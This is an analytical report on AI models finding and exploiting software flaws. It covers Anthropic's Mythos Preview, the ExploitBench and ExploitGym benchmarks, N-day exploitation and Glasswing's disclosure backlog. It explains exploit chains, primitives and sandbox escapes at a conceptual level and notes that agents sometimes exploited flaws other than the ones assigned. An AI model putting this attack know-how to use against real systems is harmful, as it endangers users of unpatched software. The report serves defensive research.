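Many attacks cross a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from someone with few permissions to code with more. The login page is a trust boundary in the weather program. Another kind of trust boundary separates an ordinary program from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the whole machine. To find a flaw at such a boundary, an agent has to identify which assumptions about one side are built into the code on the other.

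In the FreeBSD flaw, for example, the file server copied too much data from incoming requests. An outsider's request could reach the faulty code only if it included an identifier that outsiders weren't supposed to know, but Mythos Preview found that another part of the server gave most of the necessary information to anyone who asked. Someone who read only the faulty function might have concluded that outsiders couldn't reach it.

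In another case, the model found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that lets a cloud company run several customers' systems on one computer while keeping them apart. A malicious customer's system could use the flaw to write into the monitor's memory, though the model failed to produce a working exploit. The developers had written the monitor in a language that normally prevents memory errors, but the flaw was in code where they had switched that protection off. Carlini and colleagues didn't name the program because it had no patch yet, so outsiders couldn't check the claim when it appeared.

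The test by Tal and colleagues provides independent evidence, though from smaller programs. Claude Code with Opus 5 did better on flaws spread across several files than on flaws within a single file.

Attackers and defenders often have only the compiled program, which lacks the names and comments that explain what each part does. Carlini and colleagues first had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from it. They then gave the model both and asked it to search for flaws as before, checking its conclusions against the compiled program. The check matters because the reconstruction is a best guess, and a flaw in it may not exist in the real program.

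They report that this worked on closed-source browsers, operating systems and smartphone software. They published no details because none of the flaws had been fixed by April 2026. The general claim is plausible, because the best agent that Wijayadi and colleagues tested also had access only to compiled programs and still produced a crash for most of the flaws in that test.

### When nothing crashes

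To recognize a logic error, an agent must first infer what the code is for. In the weather program, no single line of code states that strangers shouldn't be able to change the settings, but several things suggest it. The page has "admin" in its name, the manual tells owners to choose a password, and the other route to the page requires one. Language models have an advantage over older tools because they can use documentation and comments as evidence.

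Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can "reliably" distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. They report flaws in web applications that would let a stranger become an administrator, log in without a password or second factor, or delete data remotely. In the Linux kernel, the model found code that deliberately reveals a memory address to ordinary programs. The code makes no stray memory access, but revealing the address undermines a defence that depends on keeping the memory layout secret.

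Carlini and colleagues don't say how often the model is right about logic errors, which would be hard to measure. Memory errors are easier to check because a detector can confirm them, and they note that Mozilla confirmed all 112 of the Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Anthropic had reported. To test for a logic error, an agent can request the weather program's settings page without a password and show that it opens, but this doesn't show whether the volunteers meant it to be open. They might have left it that way for a public demonstration, and an agent that misunderstood this would submit a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist.

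Cryptography software is easier to judge because published standards define what it must accept and reject. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, making a fake bank site look genuine to visitors. No reasonable maintainer could have intended this, and wolfSSL's developers have since fixed the flaw.

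### How often the findings are right

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts under contract to Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's findings. The experts' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

The model's severity ratings were less accurate in Anthropic's larger May review than in the April sample. Of the 1,752 findings, reviewers judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. They therefore lowered about 31% of the real flaws to medium or low. If the model's ratings had matched the experts' 89% of the time, as they did in April, that share would have been about 11% at most. The April sample may have been easier, or the model may overrate flaws in less important projects. The May figures are the better guide because the sample was almost nine times as large.

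A 90.6% rate of real flaws is still high for this kind of work. Most of the agents' reports in Semgrep's 2025 test were false, although the models, programs and scoring were too different for a direct comparison. Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's partners, found 2,000 flaws with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the rate of false reports better than that of human testers. Running the program probably accounts for much of the improvement, because an agent can test a hypothesis and discard it if it fails before reporting it.

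These percentages cover only the findings that remained after the procedure, so they don't measure how often the model's first guesses are right. They also don't measure how many flaws it missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. By May, reviewers had checked only 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical in open-source projects. Anthropic projected from the checked findings that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove to be high or critical. This projection is reasonable, but it assumes that the unchecked findings are at least as likely to be confirmed as the checked ones.

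### Small models and the right piece of code

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, the security firm AISLE challenged the idea that such results depend on an exceptional model. AISLE runs its own system for finding and repairing flaws, using models from several developers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, reports giving eight small or inexpensive models the one function that contains the FreeBSD flaw, with a short explanation of what the function does. All eight found the missing check. One of them was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify, and that is small enough to run on a good personal computer.

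The models differed much more on the OpenBSD flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger open model, explained the whole chain. Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as secure. Fort concludes that success depends mainly on the system that selects code for the model and checks its results. He argues that many cheap models examining everything could find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to choose where to look.

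This objection has some force, because Anthropic's own procedure also relies on a scaffold to divide up the work and check the findings. But the models had a lot of help in the test. Fort selected the function for them, and some prompts included hints, such as a suggestion to consider numbers that wrap around. He acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the same models could do in an unaided search.

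The original test also didn't include code without the flaw as a control, so a model that called every function vulnerable would have had a perfect score. A reader, Chase Brower, gave the repaired FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models on the repaired function three times each. They raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs, often by claiming that the length could be negative, which is impossible in that code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three of its runs.

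False alarms matter far more when a model searches a whole codebase than when it is tested on one function. Suppose a model examines 35,000 files, of which ten contain a serious flaw. If it finds all ten but also flags one in every hundred safe files, it will produce about 350 false alarms, and someone has to work out which ten of the roughly 360 reports are real. Recognising a flaw in the right function is therefore only a small part of finding it among millions of lines.

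Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, three of them leading commercial ones, on the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD code, first as a whole file and then as only the function containing the flaw. Each model had eight attempts. With the whole OpenBSD file, no model ever gave a fully correct answer, and Opus 4.6 named the wrong function every time. With only the function, Opus 4.6 identified all three parts of the flaw in one attempt and two parts in the other seven. GPT-5.4 identified two parts in six attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in all eight. The FreeBSD results followed the same pattern, and all three commercial models found the flaw in every attempt when given only the function.

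Semgrep's test was probably too hard in some respects. Semgrep doesn't report any step in which the models ran the program, which is central to Anthropic's procedure. It also counted an answer as a miss if the model's main finding was in a different function, even if that finding was another real flaw. Semgrep sells a tool that directs models to promising code, so it has an interest in showing that they need one. AISLE similarly has an interest in showing that an expensive model isn't necessary.

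Vidoc Security got a better result from the same public models by dividing files into pieces. An agent chose which lines to examine, so no researcher had to select the function. Opus 4.6 then found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. Both found the FreeBSD flaw every time, but for FFmpeg they produced only useful leads. The scans cost less than $30 per file. The test shows that a scaffold can narrow the search within a file. It is weaker evidence that a scaffold can find the right file, because Vidoc Security was trying to reproduce flaws that Anthropic had already described.

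### Searching everything with a cheap model

*System Over Model*, Fort's follow-up for AISLE, addresses this problem. It describes a program that sends every file to a small model without ranking the files first. The model writes a short briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings in several rounds. During the review, it can search the whole project for a word, for instance to see whether another file contains the missing check. It can't run the project's code or decide for itself where to look next.

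The repeated review reduced false alarms. On the file with the repaired FreeBSD function, six models together were right in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm every time in the earlier test, raised none. On the version with the flaw, five of the six models found it in at least two of three runs. The samples are small, but the results support Fort's argument that a good scaffold can make up for some of a model's weaknesses.

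Fort then ran the program on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model of that generation. The scan and all the other experiments together cost less than $100. After the model reviewed its own findings, hundreds of suspected flaws remained. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and found that some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug in the file-server code. The team also reported a memory error about 26 years old, but FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious it was.

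This is good evidence that a cheap model can find unknown flaws in a large and well-maintained program without being told where to look, but weaker evidence that such a model could have replaced Mythos Preview. Several small models could recognise the file containing the FreeBSD flaw as vulnerable, but Fort doesn't say where the flaw would have ranked among hundreds of other suspicions. A team with time to review only the top 40 might never have reached it. The reviewers also used AI coding assistants for their closer examination, so the results didn't come from the small model alone.

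A more basic limit is that the method does most of its reasoning within one file, and its instructions concentrate on memory errors. Fort tried it on the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, and it reliably detected only a handful. He expects it to miss many of the more complicated logic errors too.

Full commercial systems appear to do better. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, says its scanner found every flaw Anthropic had showcased and twelve more in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, without anyone selecting functions in advance. This is the company's own account of a product it sells. AISLE's record is easier to check because Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits it with six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet.

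Anthropic says that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The evidence supports this, and it also suggests that a better model needs less help from the scaffold. Mythos Preview found its flaws with a short request and a starting file, while the cheaper models needed detailed instructions and repeated filtering.

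## Why exploiting a flaw is harder than finding it

In early 2026, AI models could find many real flaws but could rarely exploit them. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never built a working exploit without human help, according to Carlini and colleagues. In April, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded far more often. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists this success among the company's main reasons for restricting the model.

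An attacker needs four abilities to use a flaw to take control of a defended system. With the weather program, they would have to notice the missing length check and then send a message that crashes the program. Next, they would have to turn the crash into a limited power they should not have, such as changing one chosen value in memory. Researchers call such a power a primitive. Finally, they would have to combine several primitives to make the program run their own instructions despite the system's defences.

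Finding a flaw mostly requires understanding the source code. To exploit a memory error, an attacker must also predict where the running program will put each piece of data, what will be next to it, and what the processor will do after the error occurs. A small mistake in the prediction usually just crashes the program. With some flaws, no attacker, however skilled, can do more than crash the program.

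### Why one flaw is often not enough

Memory randomisation is one defence that attackers often can't defeat with a single flaw. Each time a program starts, the operating system places its code and data at new, random locations in memory. Suppose an attacker can overwrite the weather program's record of what to do next. To take control, they have to replace it with the location of instructions that suit them, but they don't know where any instructions are. A wrong guess will probably crash the program.

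Now suppose the program has another flaw that makes it send back too much of its memory, as Heartbleed did. This flaw can't change anything, so it doesn't give the attacker control either. But the leaked data may include the location of a piece of code, and because the system moves large blocks of code together, one location can reveal many others. The attacker can then use one flaw to learn where things are and the other to change them. Combining several vulnerabilities to achieve what none achieves alone is called an exploit chain.

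An attacker has to chain together more flaws when a system has more defences. A browser runs the code from web pages in a sandbox, a restricted area with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over the code inside the sandbox still needs another flaw to get out, and perhaps another to take over the operating system. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote one browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped from both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They also describe a web page that could write directly to the operating system's kernel, but people worked with the model to extend that exploit after it had begun alone. None of the browser flaws had a patch in April, so they published no details that outsiders could check.

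### Anthropic's own tests

Carlini and colleagues compared the two models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs from web pages. Mozilla fixed all of these flaws in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of a register, one of the small stores where the processor keeps the values it is using, but didn't complete the exploit.

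The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits would not have let a web page take over the computer of someone using the full browser. The 181 figure is the number of successful attempts, many of which may have used the same few flaws. The comparison is still informative because both models faced the same reduced defences.

In another test, the models had to find the flaws themselves. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The models get one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside data. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each attempt on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control over which instructions the program runs next.

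Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100, and level 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a few at levels 3 and 4. It took control of ten fully patched programs (level 5). Even so, fewer than 2% of its crashes led to control, though more than one attempt at each entry point might have raised the share.

Anthropic ran and scored these two tests itself. Two academic benchmarks published in May 2026 provide better evidence because outside researchers designed the tasks and checked at least some of the results.

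### ExploitBench

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested how far nine models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. Each agent received the vulnerable version of V8, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it didn't have to find the flaw. It then had 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action, to build an exploit. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

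V8 ran with its normal defences on, including memory randomisation, guard values and its own sandbox, which confines a web page's data to one region of memory. This sandbox is separate from the one around the browser's processes.

The researchers divided exploitation into 16 abilities, which a program checked. For example, the program tested whether an agent could read forbidden memory by hiding a random number there and checking whether the exploit returned it. It repeated each check three times with a different memory layout. Agents submitted 429 attempted exploits that relied on a fixed memory location, and none earned credit.

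The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which three of the models reached each stage in at least one attempt.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained a limited power inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained a power outside V8's sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

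In a second version of the test, the software reminded agents to keep working if they stopped early and to finish when they were running out of turns. With these reminders, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report 21 of 41 for the two versions combined. The figure of 18 is fairer for comparing models, because the combined figure counts six attempts by Mythos Preview at each flaw.

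Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code. The paper reports that it did so on one flaw, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and later results that Cheng and colleagues cite put the number at two. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, announced that GPT-5.5 had escaped the sandbox on about half the flaws, but the paper gives at most two. Bugcrowd may have confused escaping the sandbox with gaining a power inside it, which GPT-5.5 did on 22 flaws when given reminders.

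Mythos Preview also produced some exploits that experts had thought too difficult. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview succeeded with a more reliable approach that Lee and the person who wrote one of those exploits had privately discussed and rejected as too complex. In an assessment for Bugcrowd, Brumley judges the model comparable to a well-trained specialist but not yet as good as the very best. Bugcrowd sells AI developers environments for training models in security, so it benefits from interest in this kind of ability.

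Cheng and colleagues compare running code inside V8 to taking over a single browser tab. An attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox before the attack was complete. Lee and Brumley didn't test whether the exploits worked on other versions of V8 or avoided detection by security software, and they warn against treating the scores as success rates for real attacks.

Accounts differ on who ran the Claude models. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran them and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee and Brumley say that Anthropic paid for the use of its models but had no part in the measurements. The disagreement matters less because, in both accounts, the benchmark's creators checked the results, and the scoring doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

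### ExploitGym

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *ExploitGym*, with 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Academic researchers designed it with help from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each agent received an input that triggered the flaw but did not receive the patch. It had two hours to run unauthorized code and use that code to retrieve a secret value. An AI judge then checked whether the agent had used the intended flaw.

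Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret through a different flaw from the one it was given. Sometimes it had come across a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases, agents concluded that the intended flaw was impossible to exploit and searched for a new one.

The researchers got these results with some standard defences switched off. They disabled memory randomisation for all three kinds of software, guard values in the ordinary programs, and V8's own sandbox. On Linux, they also gave ordinary users access to a feature that exposes more of the kernel to attack. They then switched the defences back on and repeated only the successful attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 flaws: 25 in ordinary programs, 17 in V8 and three in the kernel. GPT-5.5 succeeded again on 21 of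 120, and Opus 4.6 on none of its 15.

The defences therefore stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits. Against a defended V8, it exploited 17 of the flaws in ExploitGym, or 9%, compared with 44% in ExploitBench. But agents in ExploitBench had the patch and three attempts, while those in ExploitGym had one attempt without the patch. Some of the ExploitGym flaws may also be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

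Results at the two-hour limit understate the difference between the models. When given six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits well after two hours.

The Claude results also had less outside checking than the others. Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 and used only its own Claude Code as the judge, while other models had two judges from different companies. Claude Code agreed with human experts on 56 of 58 attempts, and both its mistakes gave credit for exploiting the wrong flaw. Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues say all models had identical prompts. These problems may make the figure of 157 slightly too high, but they are far too small to explain the difference from 15.

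The new benchmarks were useful partly because the older ones had become too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that several models scored close to the maximum on earlier cybersecurity tests, so GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked more alike than they were.

### Giving up too early

A model can also fail because it gives up on a flaw it could have exploited. Lee and Brumley think the public models mostly lacked the necessary reasoning ability, since many of their attempts ended with turns to spare, but a model may also stop early because it has given up. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study of agents on long exploitation tasks, takes its title from the distinction between giving up and lacking ability.

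The reminders in ExploitBench help separate the two explanations. They raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained a power inside V8's sandbox from 13 to 22, so it had been stopping early on some of them. But GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox on only one flaw with reminders, compared with two without. Early stopping therefore seems to explain some of the failures inside the sandbox but few of the failures to escape it. Reminders made Gemini 3.1 Pro perform much worse, partly because more of its attempts ended in technical errors.

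### A flaw the defences didn't cover

The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw (CVE-2026-4747) is Anthropic's most detailed public example of a model finding and exploiting a zero-day without human help. Carlini and colleagues used the same scaffold as for OpenBSD but also asked the model to write exploits, so that they could report the most serious flaws first. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit after several hours of working through hundreds of files.

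Two standard defences were missing. The setting used to build FreeBSD's kernel added guard values only to functions that store data as characters, so this function, which stored its data as whole numbers, had none. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise the location of its kernel in memory, so an attacker didn't need a second flaw to find it.

This makes the case strong evidence that the model can work alone, but weak evidence that it can defeat modern defences. Carlini and colleagues call the exploit relatively straightforward and mention that another company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the newer model's advantage was mainly that it needed no help. The case also shows defenders that a defence may be switched on for a whole system and still not protect a particular piece of code.

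### What Mythos Preview couldn't exploit

Mythos Preview did much worse when it had to attack over a network with defences in place. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that allowed out-of-bounds writes, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. It failed to build a working remote exploit for any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's several layers of defence.

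The model did better as a local attacker, someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine and wants complete control. Anthropic has nearly a dozen examples in which the model combined two, three or four Linux flaws to gain that control. Local attacks are easier because the attacker can run programs on the machine to arrange its memory and see what happens, while a remote attacker can only send data and wait for a response.

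Mythos Preview also failed to gain control through the flaw in the virtual machine monitor. A malicious customer could easily use the flaw to crash the computer that hosts other customers' systems, which would be serious for a cloud company. Carlini and colleagues say the flaw might also be useful as part of a chain of exploits.

These failures show that strong defences still worked in April 2026, but the flaws may not be safe to leave unrepaired. They might become exploitable with a better model or in combination with another flaw.

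Many defences make an attack tedious but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues think these may become much weaker because a model can easily repeat tedious steps, but they expect hard barriers such as memory randomisation to remain important. Even memory randomisation is only a barrier until the attacker finds a flaw that reveals a memory location. Mythos Preview got past it in some of its Linux exploit chains, and agents in ExploitGym sometimes did too.

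### Flaws that need no chain

The difference in difficulty between finding a flaw and exploiting it is greatest for memory errors in well-defended software. Many logic errors need no chain. For example, anyone who finds the weather program's unprotected settings page can use it immediately. Lee and Brumley make a similar point about web applications, which usually take a single step to exploit.

Smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency automatically, also lack these layers of memory protection. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each model had eight attempts to steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took about $35 million, roughly $15 million more than the next-best model. These are Anthropic's figures for its own models. The dollar total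 also depends heavily on a few contracts that hold a lot of money, so it is a poor measure of the difference in skill between models.

### Known flaws may matter more

Attackers may gain more from exploiting N-days than from finding zero-days, because they can locate the flaw from the patch and many machines remain unpatched. Building the exploit used to be the slow part. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

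In April, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half. The team describes two of these exploits in detail. One took half a day and cost less than $1,000, and the other took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Both require a permission that most hardened machines don't give ordinary users. In a few cases the model referred to published instructions, so some of its successes may have relied on material it had seen before.

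Anthropic ran a more realistic test in June with recent patches. Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. It also received 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public. SecurityWeek reports that within 18 hours the model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user greater control of the machine. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* says the model developed exploits for 18 of the 21 flaws, the first in 31 minutes. The larger number probably includes inputs that trigger a flaw without giving the attacker control, so eight is the safer figure.

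Companies take much longer than eighteen hours to update their machines, and some phones don't get a patch for months. According to Anthropic, a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the computers a company manages, and forced restarts don't come until day 11.

Exploits that take little work to develop may also disrupt how companies choose which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the Windows flaws, according to The Stack. Such ratings become less useful if they are based on an attacker needing weeks of expert work.

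In Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, Anthropic's researchers say that earlier models could probably have built N-day exploits too, given enough time and a good scaffold. They think the main change is speed and volume, and claim that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. This slightly overstates the results, because the Windows exploits took up to 18 hours and most of the patches in both tests produced no complete exploit. An attacker would also have to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But they wouldn't need to exploit every patch, and even eight exploits in 18 hours would give defenders little time.

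Attackers may still need zero-days to get into one well-protected organisation, but a recent patch and a capable model may be enough to attack large numbers of ordinary machines.

### What non-experts achieved overnight

The model also lets people with less expertise produce exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely. By morning they had a complete, working exploit. Expert security testers told the team that they would have needed weeks to write some of the other exploits the model wrote in hours.

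This is worrying but weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried, how often they failed or which programs they chose. The engineers also worked at an AI company and had colleagues who knew how to run the model on such tasks, advantages an ordinary beginner would lack. Still, the account is plausible because the FreeBSD exploit also began with a short request that took little expertise to write. A controlled study would have to give the same targets to beginners with and without the model and count how many in each group produced a working exploit.

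## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Many people who build these models expect them to help attackers at first and defenders in the end. Anthropic predicts that models like Mythos Preview will let developers make software far safer by catching flaws before release, but warns of an interim period in which people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly. Similarly, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza (2026), expects in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that code will become harder to exploit than ever once such tools are part of normal development, after "a critical window of risk".

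Both companies sell AI tools for defence, so they have an interest in predicting that defenders will eventually gain more. Neither forecast includes an estimate of how long the interim period will last, and that period matters most to anyone whose software is vulnerable now.

### The case for defenders

A company that writes its own software has an advantage over attackers because it has the source code, the design documents and the people who made the decisions. An attacker often has only the compiled program, although this matters less now that models can reconstruct source code from it. The advantage hardly exists for open-source software, which more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies run, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). The maintainers of open-source code still know better than outsiders what it is meant to do, and only they can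 change the official version.

A better argument for defenders is that developers can search new code before anyone outside has seen it. If they fix a flaw at that stage, nobody has to report it, set a disclosure deadline or install an update. This doesn't help with flaws in software already in use, such as the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. An attacker can also wait for a stronger model and run it on software that the developers checked with a weaker one.

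Defenders may also eventually run out of flaws to repair, if a program contains a limited number that a model can find and each repair removes one for good. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in one month with help from AI tools, according to BGR's *Google Discovers The First Known Case Of Hackers Using AI*. But when Mozilla moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the number of flaws it found rose more than tenfold. A program in which one model finds no more flaws may therefore still have many that the next model can find, and programmers keep adding code that may contain new ones.

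People who expect defenders to gain more often cite fuzzers, which became a standard defensive tool despite early fears that they would help attackers. But turning a crash found by a fuzzer into an attack still took a skilled person, whereas Mythos Preview can both find the flaw and write the attack. The history of fuzzers is still a good reason to expect that defenders will use AI searches routinely, but it isn't a reliable way to predict how much damage attackers might do before then.

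### The case for attackers

In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, warned of an imbalance in which "attackers gain disproportionate benefit". IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the Alliance thought companies had designed their patching and measures of risk for a slower pace.

When a program has only one layer of protection, an attacker needs just one usable flaw, while defenders have to find and repair them all. If a model finds hundreds of flaws in such a program, defenders have hundreds of repairs to make, and an attacker may be able to use any flaw they miss. When an attacker has to combine several flaws in an exploit chain, defenders can stop the attack by repairing any one of them or by noticing the intruder partway through.

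The other argument that attackers gain more is that flaws take longer to fix than to find. Models can find flaws around the clock, but people have to check the findings, write the patches and install them, and many devices get their updates late or never. The best evidence of how large this problem is comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview on their own software before comparable models spread.

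### Glasswing's figures

The partners' results are more encouraging. By 22 May 2026, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and some were fixing flaws quickly. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed.

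Anthropic has published much more about the open-source projects it scans itself. By the same date, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, and it knew of patches for 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

Most of the drop from 6,202 to 530 happened before any maintainer was involved. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report, and reviewers had finished only 1,752. The drop from 530 to 75 has several possible causes. Many reports were still well within the 90-day limit, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. Anthropic also concedes that maintainers were already overloaded and that its reports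 added to their work.

Later figures help show how much of the delay was only a matter of time. They cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with the 530 and the 75. The table uses the all-severity totals from May and November. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, copied the May totals from Anthropic's dashboard, and Anthropic gave the November totals.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
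|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of reports with a patch doubled, but the backlog of unpatched reports tripled, with more than six new reports for every new patch. The 90-day limit doesn't explain the backlog, because it had run out in August for everything Anthropic reported by May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those early reports, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch. Some reports were probably mistaken or duplicates, so the true backlog is probably smaller.

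Anthropic has also been slow to report flaws to maintainers. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a review. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of the rest.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, calls these results a "staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compares 217 fixes with the 37,966 suspected flaws. This comparison is too harsh because nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed five in six of the suspected flaws, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. The figure of 217 also comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure window closes. That may be why it is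 so much lower than the dashboard's 629.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 1,654 findings marked as duplicates as flaws that Anthropic had listed twice itself. Garrity instead takes them as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. His claim about the trend is better supported, since on either count far more flaws have been found than fixed.

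### Why maintainers asked for slower reporting

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. For each report, a maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, decide whether it matters, write a repair that doesn't break the program for existing users, and release it. The report also starts the countdown to the flaw's publication. A small team is therefore worse off receiving fifty reports in one week than over a year, even though the flaws were already there.

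Maintainers were also receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people, which they had to read before discarding. Slower reporting gives them some relief, but anyone else who finds a flaw they don't yet know about can still exploit it.

Outside review spares maintainers some of this work, but 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws reported by November had gone to them without it, in some cases at their own request. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic said at the time that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. That total fell to 3,225 in November, mainly because Anthropic discovered that many of the reports duplicated others it had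 sent or listed, so some maintainers had presumably read about the same flaw twice.

The maintainers of curl, the widely used data-transfer program, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. They judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be real but of low severity. Outside firms confirm about 94% of the findings they review, but they count a flaw as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. One project is a small sample, but it shows that a finding counted as a success for the model can still be mostly extra work for the maintainer.

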